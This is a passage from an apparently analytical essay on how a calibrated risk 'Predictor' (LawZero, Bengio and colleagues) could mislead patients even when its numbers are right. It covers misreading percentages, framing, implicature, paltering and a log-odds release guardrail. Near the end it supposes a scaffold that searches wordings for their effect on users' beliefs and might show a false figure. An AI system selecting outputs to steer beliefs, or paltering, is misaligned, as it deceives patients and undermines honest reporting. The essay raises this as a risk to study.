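Experts make similar mistakes. In one study that the review cites, a third of professional weather forecasters took deeper colour on a map of rain probability to mean heavier rain. According to the review, people make these mistakes because one definite outcome is easier to think about than several possible ones, especially when they have to make a yes-or-no decision.

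The patient who reads "2%" as "it can't happen to me" is probably doing something similar, although these experiments tested ranges and maps, not small percentages. People who pass on forecasts do it too. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists convert forecasters' percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". The confidence classifier that Bengio and colleagues describe would make the same kind of conversion in software, turning probabilities into True, False or Unknown.

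Researchers can easily miss this error because a question such as "How uncertain is this forecast?" reveals that the forecast is uncertain. The review recommends first asking people to explain the display in their own words. It also recommends using a new group for each display, because anyone who has understood one version will read the next one differently.

### Words in place of numbers

People disagree much more about what words like "unlikely" mean than about numbers like "2%", so a deployer wouldn't avoid these problems by replacing numbers with words. According to the same review, people have taken "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and "possible" has two common meanings, near 5% and near 55%. No such word could help a patient choose between a 2% risk and a 0.5% risk. In Joslyn's experiments, numbers also conveyed likelihood better than words did. Numerical probabilities led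 to better decisions and more trust than single-value forecasts did, including among people who hadn't gone to college.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in the second of its two experiments that probability words communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than they communicate a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. For example, "a serious side effect is unlikely" sounds like a reason to take the drug. A clinic that translates the Predictor's 2% into "unlikely" therefore adds a recommendation that the Predictor didn't make.

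The obvious remedy is to print the number beside the word, as in "unlikely (2%)", which David Budescu and colleagues have studied for climate reports. The number should reduce disagreement about the size of the risk, but readers would presumably still take the word as advice.

Many deployers would probably have a language model write up the Predictor's answers, which adds another step where probability words could be misunderstood. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to give a number for each of 11 probability expressions, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The models also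 gave "unlikely" a higher number than people do, so a patient who reads "unlikely" in a model's write-up may think the risk is smaller than the number the model gives for that word.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model describe a number with a word and then, separately, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by almost 28 points, worse than the 25 it would have averaged by answering "50%" every time. These averages cover the whole scale and the errors may be smaller near zero, but 4.5 points would be a large error for a 2% risk. A clinic that uses a language model to put risks into words should make it keep the original number.

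### Conditional probabilities the wrong way round

Suppose a blood test for the side effect is positive for 80% of the patients who will have it and for 10% of those who won't. A patient who tests positive may conclude that their risk is 80%. This confuses the probability of a positive test given the side effect with the probability of the side effect given a positive test.

The correct answer is easier to see in "natural frequencies", which are counts that start from a single group of people. Of 1,000 patients, 20 will have the side effect, and 16 of them test positive. Of the other 980, 98 also test positive. So 16 of the 114 patients who test positive will have the side effect, a risk of 14%. The counts contain the same information as the percentages, but they make it harder to overlook the large group of patients who won't have the side effect.

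*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* cites evidence that icon arrays (grids with one symbol per person) help people with problems of this kind, especially those less comfortable with numbers. It also cites a study in which additional text worked about as well as the pictures. This suggests that the benefit comes from seeing how the groups relate, which a clinic could show with pictures or text.

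The Predictor could give both numbers correctly. It would assign 14% to the statement "this patient will have the side effect" if the context includes a positive test, and 80% to "this patient will test positive" if the context says that the patient will have the side effect. If a scaffold reversed the patient's question, the patient would get an accurate answer to a question they hadn't asked. Showing the statement and the context beside the number would at least give the patient or a doctor a chance to notice the reversal.

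### From numbers to actions

Even when people understand a probability, they may not act accordingly. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether calibrating an AI model changes what people do with its predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and could earn a small bonus for good decisions. Each person saw 20 cases from one of five versions of the system.

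Calibration reduced the average difference between the rain model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy from about nine percentage points to less than one. But people didn't follow the calibrated predictions more closely than the uncalibrated ones, or report trusting them more.

What did help was a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. On this theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The perceived probability is

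w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for Americans. With this value, a reported 2% has the weight of about 6%, and 87% has the weight of about 75%. The correction reverses the formula, so for a true risk of 2% it would display about 0.4%, which should feel like 2%. In both experiments, people's actions correlated most strongly with predictions that were both calibrated and corrected, although in the loan experiment the difference from predictions that were only corrected wasn't statistically significant.

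This result supports the correction less than it first appears. A higher correlation means that people's actions followed the predictions more closely, not that they made better decisions. Participants also weren't asked what they believed, so the experiment didn't measure a belief gap. Someone who dreads an outcome may know that its risk is 2% and still go to as much trouble to avoid it as the formula predicts for 6%. Showing that person "0.4%" would give them a false belief in order to change a choice they may have good reasons for.

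*Cognitive Uncertainty*, by Enke and Graeber, offers a more general explanation for this pattern. It finds that when people are unsure what the best decision is, they respond only weakly to probabilities and tend towards a middle option. This could help explain why people who read "87%" said 70%, and it suggests that some patients who read "2%" will act as if the risk were higher. Others will round it down to zero. These errors are opposite, so adjusting the number to help the first group would make the second group's error worse.

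### What users think "confidence" means

Chatbots usually attach a probability to an answer, and people can differ on what they think it describes. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about percentages such as "85% confidence". Some thought this was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is.

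Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most people also saw an indication of confidence or a source. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, a tiny difference given that the percentages shown were 85% and 30%. They initially trusted percentages slightly less than labels such as "high confidence", but the differences between formats disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

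Other features of an answer can influence users' trust. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Petridis and colleagues, found that users consistently overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and that longer explanations made users more confident whether or not the answers were correct.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its 272 participants judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from an AI model that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the model's confidence in each prediction, while others saw how often it had been right about similar people. Both kinds of information helped people tell when to follow the model, and the second seemed to help slightly more.

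The second format resembles Gigerenzer's remedy because it tells people which group the percentage describes. But the two percentages came from different calculations and often differed, so the better results might have come from the numbers rather than the wording.

### What applies to a predictor that returns only a number

The findings most likely to apply to the Predictor come from studies where people saw little more than a number. They include confusion about what a percentage counts, mistaking a chance for an amount, and the pull towards the middle. Confusion between conditional probabilities should apply too, since it is a mistake about what the number is the probability of. The size of these effects is less certain, because Gigerenzer's question used 30%, the election forecasts ranged from 13% to 87%, and none of these experiments measured what patients believe after reading that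 their own risk is 2%. People may also read a number about their own health more carefully than one about an imaginary senator.

Other findings depend on the text around the number. A bare "2%" has no explanation whose length could affect a patient's trust, and no word like "unlikely" for people to interpret differently. A patient also can't mistake it for the share of an answer that is correct, because the Predictor gives no separate answer. But these problems would return if a chatbot presented the result. Longer explanations could matter even without a chatbot, because LawZero's system can release the Explainer's statements alongside the number. A patient might trust a longer list of statements more, even if it made the estimate no more accurate.

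How often people mistake a probability forecast for a definite one depends heavily on the display. Written forecasts nearly eliminated this error in Savelli and Joslyn's experiments, which is a good reason to prefer a sentence to a gauge or a coloured bar. Those experiments didn't test whether a sentence would also stop patients from rounding 2% down to zero.

Leaving out all text would therefore be a poor way to prevent misreading. It avoids the problems words create, but it rules out most of the remedies, such as naming the group a percentage describes or giving the size of a benefit. The Predictor only returns a probability, so whoever writes the scaffold has to turn "2%" into a sentence about patients, and then test whether real patients understand the sentence correctly for risks that small.

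## How can framing and implication mislead when every number is right?

A patient can understand "2%" correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. The patient in the drug example assumed that no safer drug existed because the answer didn't mention one. That inference relies on an assumption about how people answer questions, which usually holds for a doctor but not for the Predictor.

### Working out what a speaker means

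The philosopher Paul Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words literally mean. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, he began by observing that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point.

*Grice's System* lists several more specific maxims under this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more (quantity). They shouldn't say what they believe is false or lack evidence for (quality). They should be relevant (relation), and they should be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

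Suppose the patient asks a doctor how likely a serious side effect is, and the doctor says "about 2%". The maxims of quantity and relation let the patient reason like this:

1. The doctor mentioned only this drug's risk.
2. The doctor is presumably being cooperative, so I have the relevant information I need.
3. A much safer drug would be relevant, and the doctor would know about it.
4. So there probably isn't one.

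Few patients would spell this out, but the reasoning is good if the assumptions are right. Suppose half of all drugs like this one have a safer alternative, and doctors mention it nine times out of ten. When a doctor doesn't mention one, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to about 9%. But the Predictor returns "2%" whether or not a safer alternative exists, so the probability should stay at 50%. A patient who treats the Predictor like a doctor would be 41 percentage points too confident that there is no safer alternative.

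### Misleading with the truth

People can exploit this kind of reasoning deliberately. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. John will assume that her answer is relevant and take it as a "no".

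The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying, which roughly depends on what a speaker says, from misleading, which can depend on what the speaker conveys by saying it. Mary misleads John without lying, at least on the traditional definition. Some philosophers disagree. Jörg Meibauer, for example, counts a true statement as a lie if the speaker uses it to imply something they believe is false.

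What Mary did is also called "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as actively using truthful statements to give a misleading impression. In one of the paper's experiments, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated with a buyer who was working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer secretly planned. When the student asked about the plan, some buyers admitted it, some lied and said they would build homes, and some paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property.

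| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the honesty ratings for the two didn't differ significantly. People who palter judge it less harshly. In another experiment, people imagined either using a palter to sell a car or buying the car. The sellers rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while the buyers gave the sellers 2.5. In a third experiment, sellers judged their own palter more harshly when the buyer had directly asked about the problem.

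Paltering also seems to be common. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they told outright lies. These survey figures deserve more caution than the paper's experiments. Francesca Gino, a co-author, has faced allegations of data manipulation in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who handled the paltering paper's data, three other co-authors say she helped collect the survey data but not the data for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. Todd Rogers has since posted the survey data.

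The Predictor can't palter, because paltering requires an intent to mislead and the Predictor has no intentions. It also can't answer a different question, as palterers usually do, because it returns a probability for exactly the statement it receives. But the scaffold can change the question. If a patient asks "Is this the safest drug for me?", a pharmacy's scaffold could instead send the Predictor a statement about side effects and display "98% of patients like you have no serious side effect". If the pharmacy designed this to stop patients from looking further, it would be paltering, even though the number is accurate. Patients who found out would probably judge it about as harshly as a lie, especially because they had asked directly.

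### Whose implicature is it?

In most cases, nobody will be trying to suggest anything about other drugs. It is then unclear whether the answer "2%" has an implicature.

One option is that the patient has simply inferred something they had no right to infer. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, argues that a conclusion the speaker didn't intend shouldn't count as a conversational implicature. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cautions that studies of implicature in language models usually assume participants who follow the cooperative principle, but AI systems may operate on different assumptions. The Predictor does, because it doesn't choose its answers to serve a patient's purpose.

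This is a good account of the Predictor alone, but patients will usually read its answer on a page designed by a clinic, whose staff know what patients need. If a clinic can assert something by displaying the Predictor's answer, as Butlin and Viebahn's idea of proxy assertion suggests, it can presumably imply something too. For example, a page headed "Is this drug right for you?" that gives only one drug's risk invites patients to think the clinic has considered the alternatives.

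The implicature then comes from the clinic. But this explanation works less well for an open search box, where patients can ask about any drug and no staff see the answers. The clinic can't have intended to convey anything about a drug that nobody there had thought about.

A third option is that the practice of answering questions creates the implicature. Márton and Bárány describe Saul's view that Grice's theory is partly about the norms of conversation, seen from the audience's side. *Reflections on Jennifer Saul's View of Successful Communication and Conversational Implicature* discusses her distinction between "utterer-implicature", roughly what the speaker tries to implicate, and "audience-implicature", roughly what the audience takes the speaker to implicate. The patient's inference that "there is no safer drug" is an audience-implicature with no matching utterer-implicature. On a normative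 view, it matters whether the patient was entitled to draw that inference.

A medicine leaflet shows how a practice could entitle readers to infer something from an omission. Many countries require manufacturers to list known side effects, so a patient who doesn't find hearing loss on the leaflet can reasonably infer that it isn't a known side effect. The requirement makes this inference reasonable even if nobody at the company intended the patient to think about hearing loss.

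No comparable rule exists for answers from a predictor. A service could create one by promising to mention any safer licensed drug, and patients could then treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there isn't one. Without that promise, the service can prevent this inference by adding, "This figure covers only the drug you asked about; we haven't checked for safer ones." Grice held that speakers can cancel an implicature, as this sentence would.

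The practice view fits these cases best. It explains why the Predictor's raw output implies nothing about other drugs, while the same number on a clinic's advice page might. It also doesn't require anyone to have intended each implicature.

### Several true descriptions of one risk

Implicatures can also mislead patients about the drug they asked about. Suppose the serious side effect is a stroke, and 1% of similar patients would have a stroke within a year without the drug. The drug raises this to 2%. If the drug doesn't prevent any strokes, it causes about half of the strokes among patients who take it.

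A patient who reads only "2%" may think the drug causes every case counted in that figure. The clinic could describe the same facts in other ways, but each has its own risk of leading to a false conclusion.

| True description | What a patient might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| 2% of patients on this drug have a stroke within a year. | The drug causes all of these strokes. |
| The drug doubles the risk of a stroke. | A stroke is now likely. |
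| The drug causes one extra stroke per 100 patients a year. | Only one patient in 100 has a stroke. |
| 98% of patients on this drug have no stroke within a year. | The drug doesn't affect the risk. |
| The drug reduces the chance of avoiding a stroke by about 1%. | The extra risk is too small to matter. |

"Doubles the risk" is a relative comparison, and it would also be true if the risk rose from one in a million to two in a million. "One extra stroke per 100 patients" is an absolute comparison, which gives a better idea of how much harm the drug does but doesn't show that half of the strokes would happen anyway. The last row is also a relative comparison, but it looks tiny because it compares 98% with 99%, while "doubles" compares 2% with 1%.

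The untreated risk also changes the comparison with the second drug, whose 0.5% risk is half that of taking nothing. A patient who knows only the two drugs' risks would think that the second drug causes strokes, but fewer than the first.

### Gains and losses

The best-known evidence that wording changes decisions is an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group had the same choice described in deaths, so the certain option became "400 people will die", and only 22% chose it.

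*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect in an experiment with a slightly modified version of this problem. When the problem described lives saved, 71% of people preferred the certain option, compared with 55% when it described deaths, so most people preferred it either way. Each participant saw both versions, which may have encouraged consistent answers. The figures also cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly hard comprehension question.

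The patient's case is closer to "attribute framing", in which people judge one thing described in positive or negative terms. People rate a treatment more highly if they read that 85% of patients survive for five years than if they read that 15% die. McKenzie and colleagues also asked people to rate ground beef twice, described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", in either order. 45% of people gave it two different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side and could change their answers, only 15% of all participants did.

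Given these results, some patients would probably feel better about a drug after reading "98% have no stroke" than after reading "2% have a stroke". The size of the effect is hard to predict. McKenzie and colleagues note that framing affects risky choices differently when probabilities are low, and a 2% risk is much lower than the risks in the classic problem.

### What the wording reveals

Many psychologists treat framing effects as irrational, since "2% have a stroke" and "98% don't" are either both true or both false. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, reply that logically equivalent descriptions are equivalent for the listener only if the listener can't learn anything useful from the speaker's choice between them.

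Speakers' choices are often informative. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to describe a strong research team by its successes than a weak one. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, turn this into a short argument in probability. If speakers use frame A more often when some condition C holds, then

P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B)

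For example, suppose half of new treatments are better than the standard one and half are worse. Doctors give the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and the death rate for the rest. A patient who hears the survival rate should raise the probability that the treatment is better from 50% to 67%, while a patient who hears the death rate should lower it to 25%. Both patients can work out both rates, but the doctor's choice of which rate to give is evidence about how the treatment compares with the standard one.

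Some direct evidence suggests that framing effects depend on skill at inferring what speakers believe. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences like "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally says that the groups are equal but makes boys the standard of comparison. People were more likely to say that boys are naturally better at math after reading such sentences than after reading versions with the groups reversed. Those who went along with the implied comparison also scored higher on a separate test of inferring a writer's beliefs from this kind of sentence (80% against 70%). This result is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing effects come only from careless reading.

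The argument is weaker for the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such information explains the results. Each version describes both programmes in the same positive or negative terms, so the wording would somehow have to favour one of them. Other researchers suggest that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt this, because similar effects appear in gambles for money, where "at least" is a less plausible reading.

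### When nobody chose the wording

Sher and McKenzie's defence of framing effects depends on a speaker choosing the wording. Suppose a scaffold prints "X% of patients like you have a stroke" for every drug. A patient who takes the negative wording as a sign that this drug is unusually dangerous would be mistaken, because the wording doesn't depend on how the drug compares with others. The same inference would be reasonable if a doctor had chosen the wording.

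In framing experiments, too, researchers randomly assign the wording, so it reveals nothing about the treatment or the beef, yet participants still respond to it. Patients using the Predictor would probably do the same. If Holmes and colleagues are right about the role of skill, the patients who best understand doctors might be especially likely to read too much into a fixed template.

Telling patients that the wording is automatic may not be enough to stop the framing from misleading them. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect was consistently weaker when the speaker was a competitor, but only sometimes weaker when the speaker seemed less free to choose the wording. People seem to find it easier to discount wording from someone with opposed interests than wording that nobody freely chose.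 The speaker was never a machine, though, so patients might respond differently to the Predictor.

In practice, somebody often chooses the wording, and it may be the patient. A worried patient who asks "Will I have a stroke?" gets 2%, while a hopeful one who asks "Will I avoid a stroke?" gets 98%. Each may think the wording reflects the system's view of the drug, when it only reflects their own mood. If a pharmacy always shows the 98% because that sells more of the drug, the wording carries information about the pharmacy's interests but not about the drug.

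### Bad questions

An ambiguous question can also mislead. "What is my risk of a stroke from this drug?" could mean the chance of having a stroke while taking the drug, which is 2%, or the chance that the drug will cause one, which is about 1%. Bengio and colleagues require that the broader pattern of evidence, not just the surface wording, determine what a statement means. That helps the Predictor interpret each statement correctly, but it doesn't reveal which one the patient meant.

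Words like "safe" cause a different problem because they combine facts with judgement. Suppose the Predictor is certain that a drug has a 2% risk of harm, but uncertain what "safe" means. It assigns a 70% probability to the word meaning a risk below 3%, and 30% to it meaning a risk below 1%. It should then assign a 70% probability to "this drug is safe". A patient could easily take this to mean a 30% chance of harm, although the risk is only 2%.

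A loaded question presupposes something that may be false. Suppose a patient asks whether a manufacturer has stopped hiding strokes from regulators. The evidence gives a 95% probability that it never hid any, 3% that it did but has stopped, and 2% that it still does. If "has stopped" is true only when the manufacturer used to hide strokes and no longer does, the Predictor should answer 3%. The patient may then conclude that the manufacturer is almost certainly still hiding them, when the probability of that is 2%.

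Philosophers disagree about how to treat such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on lying discusses a childless beggar who says that all his children need medical attention. On one view, his statement is neither true nor false. If the same applies to "has stopped hiding strokes", the Predictor shouldn't receive the question, because Bengio and colleagues allow only statements that are either true or false. The scaffold would first have to detect the assumption and ask the Predictor whether the manufacturer ever hid anything.

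Narrow questions are probably the most common problem, since patients can't ask about things they don't know matter. A patient who plans to take the drug for ten years but asks about only one year is told 2%. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the ten-year risk would be about 18%, compared with 10% without treatment and 5% on the second drug. A good doctor would ask how long the patient expected to take the drug. Human sellers also benefit from narrow questions. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who didn't ask directly never learned about the fault.

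### Adding the missing numbers

One remedy is for the scaffold to ask more questions than the patient did. Along with the original answer, it could return the probability of the opposite outcome, the risk without treatment (the baseline) and the risk with the most obvious alternative. The patient would then read:

"Of 1,000 patients like you who take this drug, about 20 have a stroke within a year and 980 don't. Without treatment, about 10 would have a stroke. With the other common drug for your illness, about 5 would."

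This corrects several of the earlier mistakes. With the untreated figure, the patient no longer blames the drug for every stroke and can easily work out both "doubles the risk" and "one extra stroke per 100 patients". The last sentence corrects the belief that nothing safer exists. Patients also see the positive and negative outcomes together, whatever their mood.

Some evidence supports including both outcomes. In 1995, Anton Kühberger pointed out that the certain option in the disease problem mentions only the people saved or only the people who die. When the description gave both, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the framing effect disappeared. The experiment was about choosing between public health programmes, though, so the result may not hold for patients reading about a small risk of their own.

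Asking for the opposite outcome also gives the clinic a quick way to check the Predictor. If it gives 2% for a stroke and 95% for no stroke, at least one number is wrong. But asking for the opposite doesn't help with loaded questions. The Predictor would give 97% for the statement that the manufacturer has not stopped hiding strokes, and that answer sounds even more like an accusation.

The stroke rate among untreated patients may also be the wrong baseline, because those patients may be younger or healthier than those who take the drug. If this patient's own risk without treatment were 1.5%, the drug would add half a percentage point rather than a full one. The scaffold should therefore request a prediction of this patient's risk if they took nothing, rather than the stroke rate among untreated patients.

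The hardest choice is which alternative to show. Once the page mentions another drug, patients may assume it is the best alternative available, which is a new implicature with the same weakness as the old one. A pharmacy could exploit this by comparing the 2% drug with one with a 4% risk and leaving out the one at 0.5%. The 2% drug would then look like the careful choice, even though every number would be accurate.

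A fixed rule, such as always showing the licensed drug with the lowest stroke risk, would prevent that. But this drug might barely treat the illness, or might damage the kidneys. The Predictor could estimate all of these risks, but somebody would still have to decide which ones to include in the comparison, and a patient with weak kidneys might need a different rule.

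## What if the system can predict that its answer will be misread?

Studies of weather and election forecasts show how often people misread a percentage, and a Predictor trained on such studies could make similar estimates for its own answers. LawZero expects the Predictor to forecast the effects of releasing an answer when explicitly asked. A clinic could therefore ask how likely it is that a patient who reads "2%" will conclude that the side effect can't happen to them. If the Predictor estimates 40% and the clinic releases the 2% figure anyway, it is harder to call the patient's mistake an accident.

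### Accepting a false belief as a side effect

People "obliquely" intend a result if they foresee it as a side effect of what they are doing and go ahead anyway. Krstić, who defends the functional account of deception, illustrates this with the film *Yes Man*. Carl is playing a game in which he has to say yes to everything. Alison, who doesn't know about the game, asks him to move in with her, and he says yes because the rules require it. He knows his answer will give her a false belief about what he wants, but that isn't his aim. Krstić counts this as intentional deception with an oblique intention.

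Krstić (2023) argues in *Lying* that many lies thought to involve no intention to deceive actually involve an oblique one. Sneddon (2024) replies in *Lying and oblique intention* that Krstić is wrong about these cases and about the very notion of oblique intention. One reason to doubt the notion is that someone may expect a side effect, and even want it, without acting in order to bring it about, as *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a book chapter on criminal law, points out. Ward and colleagues also define intention narrowly, so their test doesn't count side effects as intended.

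Criminal law sometimes treats foresight as intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber's purpose isn't to kill the passengers, but their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. Under the English case *R v Woollin*, a jury may infer intention from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this.

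A 40% chance of misreading is far from a virtual certainty, so by this standard the clinic doesn't obliquely intend to mislead any particular patient. If it shows the same page to 1,000 patients, however, it can be virtually certain that hundreds will misread it, so it would obliquely intend to mislead some of them. But this reasoning implausibly implies that anyone who prints enough copies of a health leaflet intends to mislead some of its readers.

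Ashton reports a refinement by the legal scholar J. C. Smith, who argued that people don't obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. A father who throws his child from a burning house knows that the child will be badly hurt, but he does it to save the child from the fire. Similarly, if the clinic published its page to correct patients' belief that the side effect couldn't happen to them, and the share who believed this fell from 60% to 40% after they saw the page, the clinic didn't obliquely intend the errors that remain. The clinic couldn't say the same if the page had raised the share from 25% to 40%.

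A clinic that knowingly released the page in that second situation would be deceiving patients if oblique intention is enough for deception and hundreds of certain errors count as foreseen. On the functional accounts, it would be deceiving them only if the misreading helped explain why it kept the page. Which label is right would matter little to the patient, but comparing what patients believe with what they would have believed otherwise is useful under either.

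### Who foresees the misreading?

Krstić accepts that nobody can obliquely intend a result without realising that it will follow. The Predictor may return 2% for the side effect without estimating anything about the patient's beliefs, since it forecasts those beliefs only when a query calls for it.

One can reasonably argue that the Predictor foresees the misreading anyway. A doctor who, if asked, would immediately say "about four in ten patients take it that way" knows this even while thinking about something else. People know most things in this way, and the information in the Predictor's weights is similarly available.

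The case against is that foresight matters to oblique intention because the person could have held back and didn't. The Predictor can't, because it always returns a number and only the scaffold can withhold it. Even if the Predictor has just estimated a 40% chance that its answer will be misread, it doesn't decide whether to accept that risk.

Some questions also blur the distinction between asking and not asking. If patients who feel safe skip their blood tests, their mistake raises their risk, so an accurate forecast of the side effect has to allow for how patients will react to the number. The Predictor might then take the misreading into account without being asked about it, but only as a fact that changes the estimate, like the patient's age. The argument that it can't accept or reject the misreading still holds, and it seems to me the stronger of the two.

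The scaffold is a better candidate, because it can have both the answer and the forecast of misreading before it selects what to release. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) offers definitions that could apply to such software. The definitions don't require knowing what an actor values, but they assume that it acts to get as much of that as possible. A scaffold that searches for the best outcome might fit this assumption, but one that only compares a number with a threshold fits it poorly.

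The deployer chose the threshold and can know what the scaffold computed. The judge in one murder trial told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see what he intended, but Ashton notes that people can look inside an algorithm, so its estimate of a result is an observable fact. If the clinic's logs contain the 40% forecast and its staff have read them, the clinic foresees the misreading in the ordinary sense.

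If the clinic never asks the system whether its answer will be misread, there will be no forecast to find. But the clinic shouldn't be able to avoid knowing this way, since asking takes so little effort. Ashton points out that courts sometimes treat wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it. A clinic that had never heard of such misreadings is in a different position from one that switched off the check because it didn't want to see the result.

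### How the guardrail would handle a misreading

Bengio and colleagues use log-odds to measure how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | no release), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]

If the result is negative, the guardrail counts it as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

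LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system's designers choose which harm to check for, so a clinic could choose "this patient believes that the side effect can't happen to them". Suppose 25% of patients would believe this without the answer and 40% would believe it after reading the answer "2%". Releasing the answer would then double the odds of the false belief, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3. The log odds would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

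The clinic then rewrites the page to say that about two in a hundred patients like this one have the side effect, and that nobody can yet tell which two. If this cuts the share with the false belief from 40% to 28%, the increase is only about 0.15, and the answer passes. The formula doesn't account for the wording, since it compares releasing a number with releasing nothing, so the clinic would have to describe the page in the context it gives the Predictor.

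The log-odds scale suits rare disasters better than common misunderstandings, as two further cases show.

| Case | False belief without the answer | False belief with it | Extra people misled per 100 | Increase in log-odds | Result at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2%" alone | 25% | 40% | 15 | 0.69 | Withheld |
| Reworded page | 25% | 28% | 3 | 0.15 | Released |
| A common mistake | 25% | 35% | 10 | 0.48 | Released |
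| A rare mistake | 1% | 2% | 1 | 0.70 | Withheld |

The guardrail would release an answer that misleads ten more people in every hundred but withhold one that misleads only one more. Doubling a small risk is a good reason to withhold an answer if the danger is a deadly toxin. A clinic concerned about misreadings would probably do better to count the extra people misled.

The calculation also leaves out what patients gain from an answer. Perhaps the other 60% of patients who read "2%" understand it correctly, and none of them would have known the risk otherwise. Withholding the number then prevents 15 false beliefs per hundred patients, but it also keeps 60 patients from learning the risk. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that settings where it carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Medicine is often such a setting, because a patient who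 gets no answer still has to decide whether to take the drug.

Small increases can also add up. If a patient asks four questions about the drug and each answer raises the odds of the false belief as much as the reworded page did, every answer passes, but together they raise the share of such patients who hold the false belief from 25% to about 38%, an increase of 0.62. Bengio and colleagues recognise this general problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread across its answers.

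### What LawZero's safety theorem adds

LawZero's theorem offers little reassurance here because it covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, and a single wrong forecast could let a misleading answer past the guardrail. If one Predictor in a hundred estimated that 28% of users would be misled when the true share was 40%, the chance of that failure would be 1%.

Such forecasts would also be hard to check. Bengio and colleagues classify people's beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor can only infer them from what people say and do. A clinic would have to survey patients to check the forecasts.

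### Searching for the wording that works

A scaffold that can forecast misreadings could also try many wordings and show the one forecast to mislead the fewest patients. This could help many people, but the scaffold would then be choosing its output for its effect on users' beliefs, a kind of selection that LawZero keeps out of the Predictor's training. By Ward and colleagues' test, the scaffold would intend those beliefs, and the system would have a goal even though the Predictor still had none.

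A scaffold that aims to give patients true beliefs might do so by telling them something false. If the drug's true risk is 2%, but patients who read "2%" tend to believe 5% and patients who read "0.5%" tend to believe 2%, the search would favour "0.5%". The clinic could prevent this by allowing only sentences that the Predictor considers true, but a true sentence can still mislead patients about something the search doesn't measure. For example, leaving a safer drug off the page might help patients judge this drug's risk correctly, but the page wouldn't tell them that the safer drug exists.

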